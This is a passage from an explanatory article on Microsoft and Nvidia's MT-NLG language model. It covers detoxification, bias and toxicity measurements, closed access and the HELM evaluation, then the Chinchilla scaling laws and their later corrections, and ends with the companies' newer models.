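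The treatment worked better on small models. It lowered the smallest model's toxicity probability by 27 points, from 57% to 30%, but the largest model's by only 16. More passes over the text reduced toxicity slightly more but left the model less accurate than the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter one, which scored 60.0%. The best compromise was to freeze the original parameters and train only small extra layers, called adapters. Even with adapters, when the opening was toxic, the model produced at least one toxic continuation 79% of the time.

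A different method, DExperts, leaves the model unchanged and steers its word choice with two other models, one fine-tuned on clean text and one on toxic text. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it reduced toxicity probability from 59% to 18%, but nearly doubled perplexity and lowered accuracy by eight points. Wang and colleagues did not report trying it on the largest model.

A model made less toxic can still be biased. Perspective API tends to give higher toxicity scores to text that mentions minorities, so a filter based on it can remove harmless text about them. Wang and colleagues checked for this only on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. After detoxification, its perplexity rose by 1.6 on sentences about Hispanic people and by 1.2 or 1.3 on those about other ethnic groups. The difference is small relative to the starting perplexities, since the model already predicted the sentences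 about Hispanic people worst. The check does not show whether the stereotypes that Smith and colleagues found in MT-NLG would have remained after detoxification.

Later work has made detoxification easier to transfer between models. In *UniDetox* (2025), text distilled from GPT-2 XL also reduced toxicity in three models of about 7 billion parameters, without separate tuning for each. Those models are far smaller than MT-NLG, so the result does not show whether very large models are harder to detoxify.

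### Who had access?

Microsoft and Nvidia did not publish the model's weights, the trained values of its parameters. In the October announcement, they looked forward to seeing how MT-NLG would "shape tomorrow's products", but they did not name any products or offer outsiders a way to use the model.

Microsoft gave some academics access to the model. Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested it through Microsoft's Turing Academic Program, calling it TNLG v2 (530B). They sent it about 591,000 queries, and the provider covered the cost. Nvidia also planned to offer commercial access. In September 2022 it announced the NeMo LLM Service, a cloud service that would include a pretrained model it called Megatron 530B, with early access due to start the following month. That November, the Stanford team still classed the model as closed, unlike GPT-3 and other models that anyone could pay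 to query.

The software was much easier to get than the model. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, the two libraries used to train MT-NLG, are open source, so a developer with enough GPUs could train a network of similar design from scratch, but would not have MT-NLG's trained weights.

Hugo Affaticati and Jon Shelley of Microsoft reported a "530B-parameter benchmark" on Azure, the company's cloud service. It tested the speed of NeMo Megatron, Nvidia's framework for building language models, which was then in open beta. The time per training step fell from 88.2 seconds on 105 virtual machines to less than 56 on 175. Such a test needs a network of the right size, but not a trained one. Azure customers could rent the machines and use the framework, but the benchmark did not give them access to MT-NLG.

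### The outside test

HELM, the Stanford project, was the main independent evaluation of MT-NLG. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core tasks, usually with five solved examples in the prompt. They ranked the models by how often each beat another on the same task.

MT-NLG came second in accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first, winning more than 90% of its comparisons, and an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, a tenth as many as MT-NLG, came a close third. Unlike MT-NLG, the OpenAI and Anthropic models had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, often using people's judgments of its answers. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improved accuracy more efficiently than size alone. The comparison supports this, although the models also differed in their training data, and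 OpenAI had not disclosed the size of its model.

The order of second and third place is less certain, because a different question format could have changed the ranking. Liang and colleagues found that the Anthropic model did best on most multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed all the answers together, while five other models did best when they scored each answer separately.

MT-NLG's size seems to have helped most with factual recall. It answered 38.5% of a set of real search questions without any reference text, compared with 28.7% for the Anthropic model and 38.9% for text-davinci-002. On a test of facts from Wikidata, it scored 34.3% and the Anthropic model scored 22.3%. It also scored highest of all 30 models on both summarisation tests, as measured by the word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one.

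However, the model's accuracy on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers introduced small changes such as typing errors.

MT-NLG also came second in fairness, which HELM measures by how accurate a model remains when researchers alter the text, for example by rewriting it in another dialect. This is compatible with the results on ethnicity, because a model can score well on fairness and still associate Black people with insulting adjectives. In another HELM test, which used tweets by actual speakers, every model tested, including MT-NLG, predicted tweets in African American English noticeably worse than tweets in White English.

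The project's main test for stereotypes was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. A passage might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might ask which of them is forgetful. If the passage doesn't give that information, the right answer is "unknown". MT-NLG got 44.9% of all the questions right, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three answers. It was the third most accurate model, far behind text-davinci-002 at 89.5%.

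On the ambiguous passages, only the three models most accurate on BBQ tended to make mistakes that followed common social stereotypes. The other models' mistakes tended to go against the stereotypes, which surprised the researchers. When the passage did contain the answer, all the models, including MT-NLG, tended to answer against the stereotypes. These results are more mixed than those from the developers' own tests, and three models are too few to show that better models are generally more prejudiced.

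On toxicity, the Stanford figures look much milder than Nvidia's. With non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, no model in HELM produced toxic text more than 5% of the time, while Wang and colleagues reported 51% for the 530-billion-parameter model. Most of the gap comes from the way they counted. HELM reports the share of continuations that are toxic, and Wang and colleagues counted an opening if any one of 25 continuations was. A model with a 2.8% chance of a toxic continuation each time would produce at least one in 25 tries about 51% of the time:

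1 − (1 − 0.028)^25 ≈ 0.51

The two results are therefore compatible. The lower figure is more relevant to a person who asks one question, and the higher one to a company that serves millions of people. In ordinary tasks, toxic text was even rarer. MT-NLG had the highest rate of any model on one set of news summaries, but that rate was only 0.6%.

### Was it right to keep the model closed?

The developers' findings are a fair reason to withhold the weights. Anyone who downloaded them could have built a product without the countermeasures that Smith and colleagues thought essential, and the companies could not have recalled the weights. The Nvidia study found no easy fix to include in a release. Liang and colleagues also pointed to Yannic Kilcher, who showed in 2022 that further training can make such models more toxic.

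Disinformation was another worry. In HELM, paid raters judged headlines that six models had written to support given claims, including false claims about COVID-19 and climate change. For most of the models, the raters found that the headlines supported the claim and were convincing in style. The researchers left out MT-NLG because they did not yet have all its results when they chose the models.

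The same experiment shows that withholding this particular model gave little protection. Meta's OPT, with 175 billion parameters, was free to download. Its headlines scored 3.8 out of 5 for supporting the claim and 4.3 for style, compared with 4.2 and 4.4 for text-davinci-002, the best of the six models. A propagandist had little reason to want MT-NLG, which, according to Wang and colleagues, needed 16 A100 GPUs just to generate text.

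The argument against closed access is that outsiders have to rely on the developers' account of what a model does. Smith and colleagues hoped their work would support research on countermeasures, but researchers without access to the model could not test countermeasures on it. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), which introduced HELM to the public, used MT-NLG as its example of a closed model. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* presented HELM as a form of public reporting on AI models, particularly closed ones.

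Liang and colleagues recommended that developers let researchers query unreleased models under supervision, not that companies publish everything. Microsoft did roughly this for them. This seems the better answer for MT-NLG, since the danger of putting a biased model into products is no reason to stop researchers from measuring its bias. HELM found the model's weakness with typing errors and its stereotyped answers on BBQ without anyone releasing the weights.

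Supervised access has limits, though. The owner decides who gets it, and HELM lacked Google and DeepMind's largest models because the Stanford team could not get access to them. The team also left MT-NLG out of its experiments on prompt wording because the model was slow to answer, even though Smith and colleagues had found it sensitive to wording. Researchers who can only send queries cannot examine the network's internal activations or search its training text for the test questions.

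## Why did the Chinchilla results undercut it within six months?

In March 2022, less than six months after the MT-NLG announcement, researchers at DeepMind concluded that the largest language models had far too many parameters for the amount of text used to train them. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, less than a seventh of MT-NLG's total. Its training text came to 1.4 trillion tokens, about five times as many as MT-NLG's. Training Chinchilla took about two-thirds as much computation as training MT-NLG, and it did as well or better on nearly every test the two had in common.

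The result contradicted Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most of any extra computation into a larger model. It also contradicted Microsoft's view that MT-NLG's short training was a merit. A larger model learns more from each token, but each token also takes more computation, in proportion to the number of parameters. The same computation could therefore have trained a smaller model on several times as much text.

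### How DeepMind found the best size

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the compute-optimal mix of model size and amount of training text, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best mix in three ways.

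One method was to train models of each size for four different lengths of time and then find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of computation. A second was to fix nine computation budgets and vary the size of the model within each. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because the budget ran out before they had seen enough text, so the best size for each budget was in between, where the loss was lowest. The third was to fit a formula to the final losses of all these runs.

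The three methods gave similar answers. The best model size grew as the compute budget to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, and the best number of training tokens grew as the budget to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54. A developer with ten times the computation should therefore make both the model and the training text about three times larger. Kaplan and colleagues had put the powers at 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for tokens.

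Hoffmann and colleagues' projections come to 20 to 22 tokens per parameter at every model size they listed, the source of the popular rule of 20. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Gopher, DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model, was trained on 1.1. MT-NLG was trained on 0.51, the lowest of the five large models in their comparison.

### What the rule implies for MT-NLG

Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If D is 20N, this becomes 120N², and MT-NLG's computation would have suited a model of

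N = √(8.6 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 85 billion parameters,

trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. A model that kept all 530 billion parameters would have needed about 10.6 trillion tokens, 39 times as many as MT-NLG had, and 39 times the computation. On 2,240 of Selene's GPUs, that would have taken more than five years.

The fitted formula shows how much the imbalance cost:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are penalties for having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. For MT-NLG, they give

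L = 1.6934 + 0.0429 + 0.2274 = 1.9637.

These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They noticed that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind's other two methods and Chinchilla itself pointed to 20. The DeepMind team confirmed the cause, which was that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula also implies a ratio of about 20:

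L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The table applies both versions to MT-NLG, to two other models, and to the 85-billion-parameter model that would have suited MT-NLG's budget.

| Model | Size penalty (original) | Data penalty (original) | Loss (original) | Size penalty (corrected) | Data penalty (corrected) | Loss (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.062 | 0.221 | 1.976 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
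| MT-NLG | 0.043 | 0.227 | 1.964 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 85 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 0.080 | 0.135 | 1.908 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 1.963 |

MT-NLG's data penalty is more than five times its size penalty in the original version and more than three times in the corrected one. Its predicted loss is only about 0.013 lower than GPT-3's, although it used 2.7 times as much computation. That fits its modest lead over GPT-3 on most tests. The 85-billion-parameter model would have lowered GPT-3's predicted loss by three to five times as much.

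The correction weakens the case against large models. With the original constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 270 billion tokens would only have equalled Chinchilla. A model of about 4.3 trillion parameters could have matched it with the same number of tokens under the corrected constants, though training it would have taken an enormous amount of compute.

All of these figures are extrapolations, because the largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The formula is also least reliable for models trained on very little text for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were much higher than the formula predicts. MT-NLG had 0.51 tokens per parameter, which is not far above that.

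The predictions can't be used to judge MT-NLG's measured loss of 1.85, because they apply to DeepMind's text and Smith and colleagues measured the 1.85 on their own text. Some text is easier to predict, and loss per token also depends on how a developer's software divides words into tokens.

### Chinchilla against MT-NLG

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two models on five tests without solved examples in the prompt. The scores are in per cent correct.

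| Test | MT-NLG | Chinchilla | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.6 | 77.4 | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.2 | 80.8 | +0.6 |
| PiQA | 82.0 | 81.8 | −0.2 |
| Winogrande | 73.0 | 74.9 | +1.9 |
| BoolQ | 78.2 | 83.7 | +5.5 |

The two models nearly tie on the first three tests. Only BoolQ shows a large gap, and MT-NLG's score on that test depended heavily on the prompt, rising to 84.8 when the prompt included solved examples. The DeepMind researchers wrote in their abstract that Chinchilla "uniformly and significantly outperforms" a list of models that includes MT-NLG. That claim is too strong for these results, but they do show that a model less than a seventh of the size could match MT-NLG with a third less computation.

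The biggest difference is on RACE-h, a set of exam questions about a text, where Chinchilla scored 82.3 with examples and MT-NLG 47.9. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that these scores are not comparable because Microsoft and Nvidia used a different prompt format. A format that makes the task unclear can make a model score below its ability. Gopher, tested with DeepMind's format, scored 71.6, so most of the 34-point gap predates Chinchilla. The gain of nearly 11 points from Gopher to Chinchilla is a better guide to what the extra training text achieved.

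Gopher is generally the fairer comparison. DeepMind trained it with the same amount of computation as Chinchilla, on the same collection of text and with nearly the same design, though the training procedure differed slightly. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that this is only one pair of large models, and they ran no tests at sizes in between.

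Chinchilla was also much cheaper to use. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two A100s, while MT-NLG's take up more than a terabyte.

### PaLM takes the size record

MT-NLG lost its size record within days of the Chinchilla paper, when Google announced PaLM in April 2022. PaLM was a dense model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. That was still far below the 20 that DeepMind recommended, but Google had hardly any time to act on the advice.

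PaLM was only 2% larger than MT-NLG but had nearly three times as much training text, so comparing them roughly shows the effect of more text at a fixed size. Without solved examples, PaLM scored 88.0% on BoolQ to MT-NLG's 78.2%, 81.1% on Winogrande to 73.0%, and 83.4% on HellaSwag to 80.2%. They were almost level on PiQA, at 82.3% and 82.0%. The corrected formula gives PaLM a loss of 1.950 and MT-NLG a loss of 1.995, and nearly all of that difference comes from the data term. PaLM also differed in its design and kind of training text, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gain.

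Google used its hardware more efficiently too. PaLM trained on 6,144 of Google's own TPU chips at about 46% of their peak speed, not counting repeated work, compared with about 30% for MT-NLG. Google didn't use pipeline stages, which avoided the idle time they caused in MT-NLG's training, estimated at 12% to 18%.

### Why the two scaling laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its runs, so in the shorter runs the rate had barely begun to fall. DeepMind found that a model does best when the rate finishes falling just as training ends, and the best result for each of the 1,500 compute budgets it examined came from the last 15% of a run. Microsoft and Nvidia stopped training MT-NLG 79% of the way through its schedule, which probably made the model slightly worse too.

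The learning rate was a minor cause of the disagreement. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how fast the best model size grew with computation after each change, on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages.

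| Setup, with each change added to the last | Power of the budget |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimizer for each model size, at a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than the familiar 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 by correcting their raw result of 0.88 for batch size.

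The main errors all affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer, which turns the network's output into probabilities, undercounted the computation by about 10% in large models but by up to 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, though many small models should have finished training before then. The fixed batch size left small models with only a few hundred updates. At small budgets, these last two problems made models seem to need more text than they did. As budgets rose, the need for text therefore appeared to grow slowly and the best model size quickly.

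With the errors fixed, Porian and colleagues reproduced DeepMind's result even with a constant learning rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's guidance also held up under deliberate changes to parts of the analysis. The exact ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain. Porian and colleagues' best ratios ranged from 11 to 22, and Besiroglu and colleagues cited evidence that better text lowers the ratio. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different loss formula that mostly fits better than DeepMind's. On one full set of training runs, though, it was only slightly more accurate at the farthest extrapolations, which matter most for a model of MT-NLG's size.

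### Was the design a mistake?

MT-NLG was not too large by the standards of 2021. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the best model size as 1.3 billion × C^0.73 parameters, where C is the training computation in units of 8.64 × 10^19 operations. For MT-NLG's budget, this gives roughly a trillion parameters. Other developers were making similar choices, and trained most large models of the time on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind later estimated that its own model, Gopher, was about four times too large.

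The amount of available text was also a practical limit. The whole MT-NLG dataset had 339 billion tokens, so training on 1.7 trillion would have meant going through it five times or collecting five times as much text. But the developers had processed only two snapshots of Common Crawl and could have filtered more of them.

MT-NLG was also a test of training systems. Smith and colleagues devoted the first part of their paper to the hardware and 3D parallelism, and hoped their work would help others build large-scale training infrastructure. An 85-billion-parameter model would have been a much weaker test of how to split a network over 280 GPUs. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that the race to train larger models had produced "substantial engineering innovation".

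This defence has limits, because Nvidia had already measured the training speed of a trillion-parameter network without training it fully. A complete run can show things that a short one cannot, such as whether training stays stable for weeks. But the design was a wasteful way to get the best language model from the available computation, and neither scaling law supports using less text than GPT-3 with a larger compute budget.

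### What Microsoft and Nvidia build now

Many developers now train models well past 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises only the computation used in training, but a popular model may use far more to answer users. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models trained past that ratio as deliberately overtrained, to make them small and cheap to run.

According to the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would reach the same loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more computation than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. At two operations per parameter per token, the smaller model would need less computation overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use.

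Both companies have also moved to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Their ratio of tokens to parameters can therefore be calculated with either total or active parameters. The rule of 20 comes from dense models and does not carry over directly to either ratio, but both ratios are far higher than MT-NLG's.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
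|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | about 1 trillion | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 30 | 860 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 121 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 207 | 2,100 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 36 | 360 |

The Microsoft model's parameter counts come from Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1*, and its token count comes from the model card, as quoted by The Stack. Nvidia published the figures for its models in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

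Microsoft's newer MAI-Base-2, announced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them per token, less than a sixth as many as MT-NLG. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, its initial training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. That came to 14.6 million GPU-hours, more than five times MT-NLG's total, on much faster chips. Microsoft reported needing 4.2 to 12.3 times less computation than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base to reach similar scores on several tests, and said it had used part of its efficiency gains to make the model larger.

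Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, also from October 2026, has 120 billion parameters and was trained on about 26 trillion tokens (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*). On 1 December, Nvidia announced a successor, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027.

Among these models, Nemotron 3 Ultra is the closest to MT-NLG in total size, with 4% more parameters and 108 layers to MT-NLG's 105. But it uses only a tenth as many parameters as MT-NLG for each token, and Nvidia trained it on 74 times as much text. Its main training run took nearly eight times as much computation as MT-NLG's, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. Nvidia published its weights.
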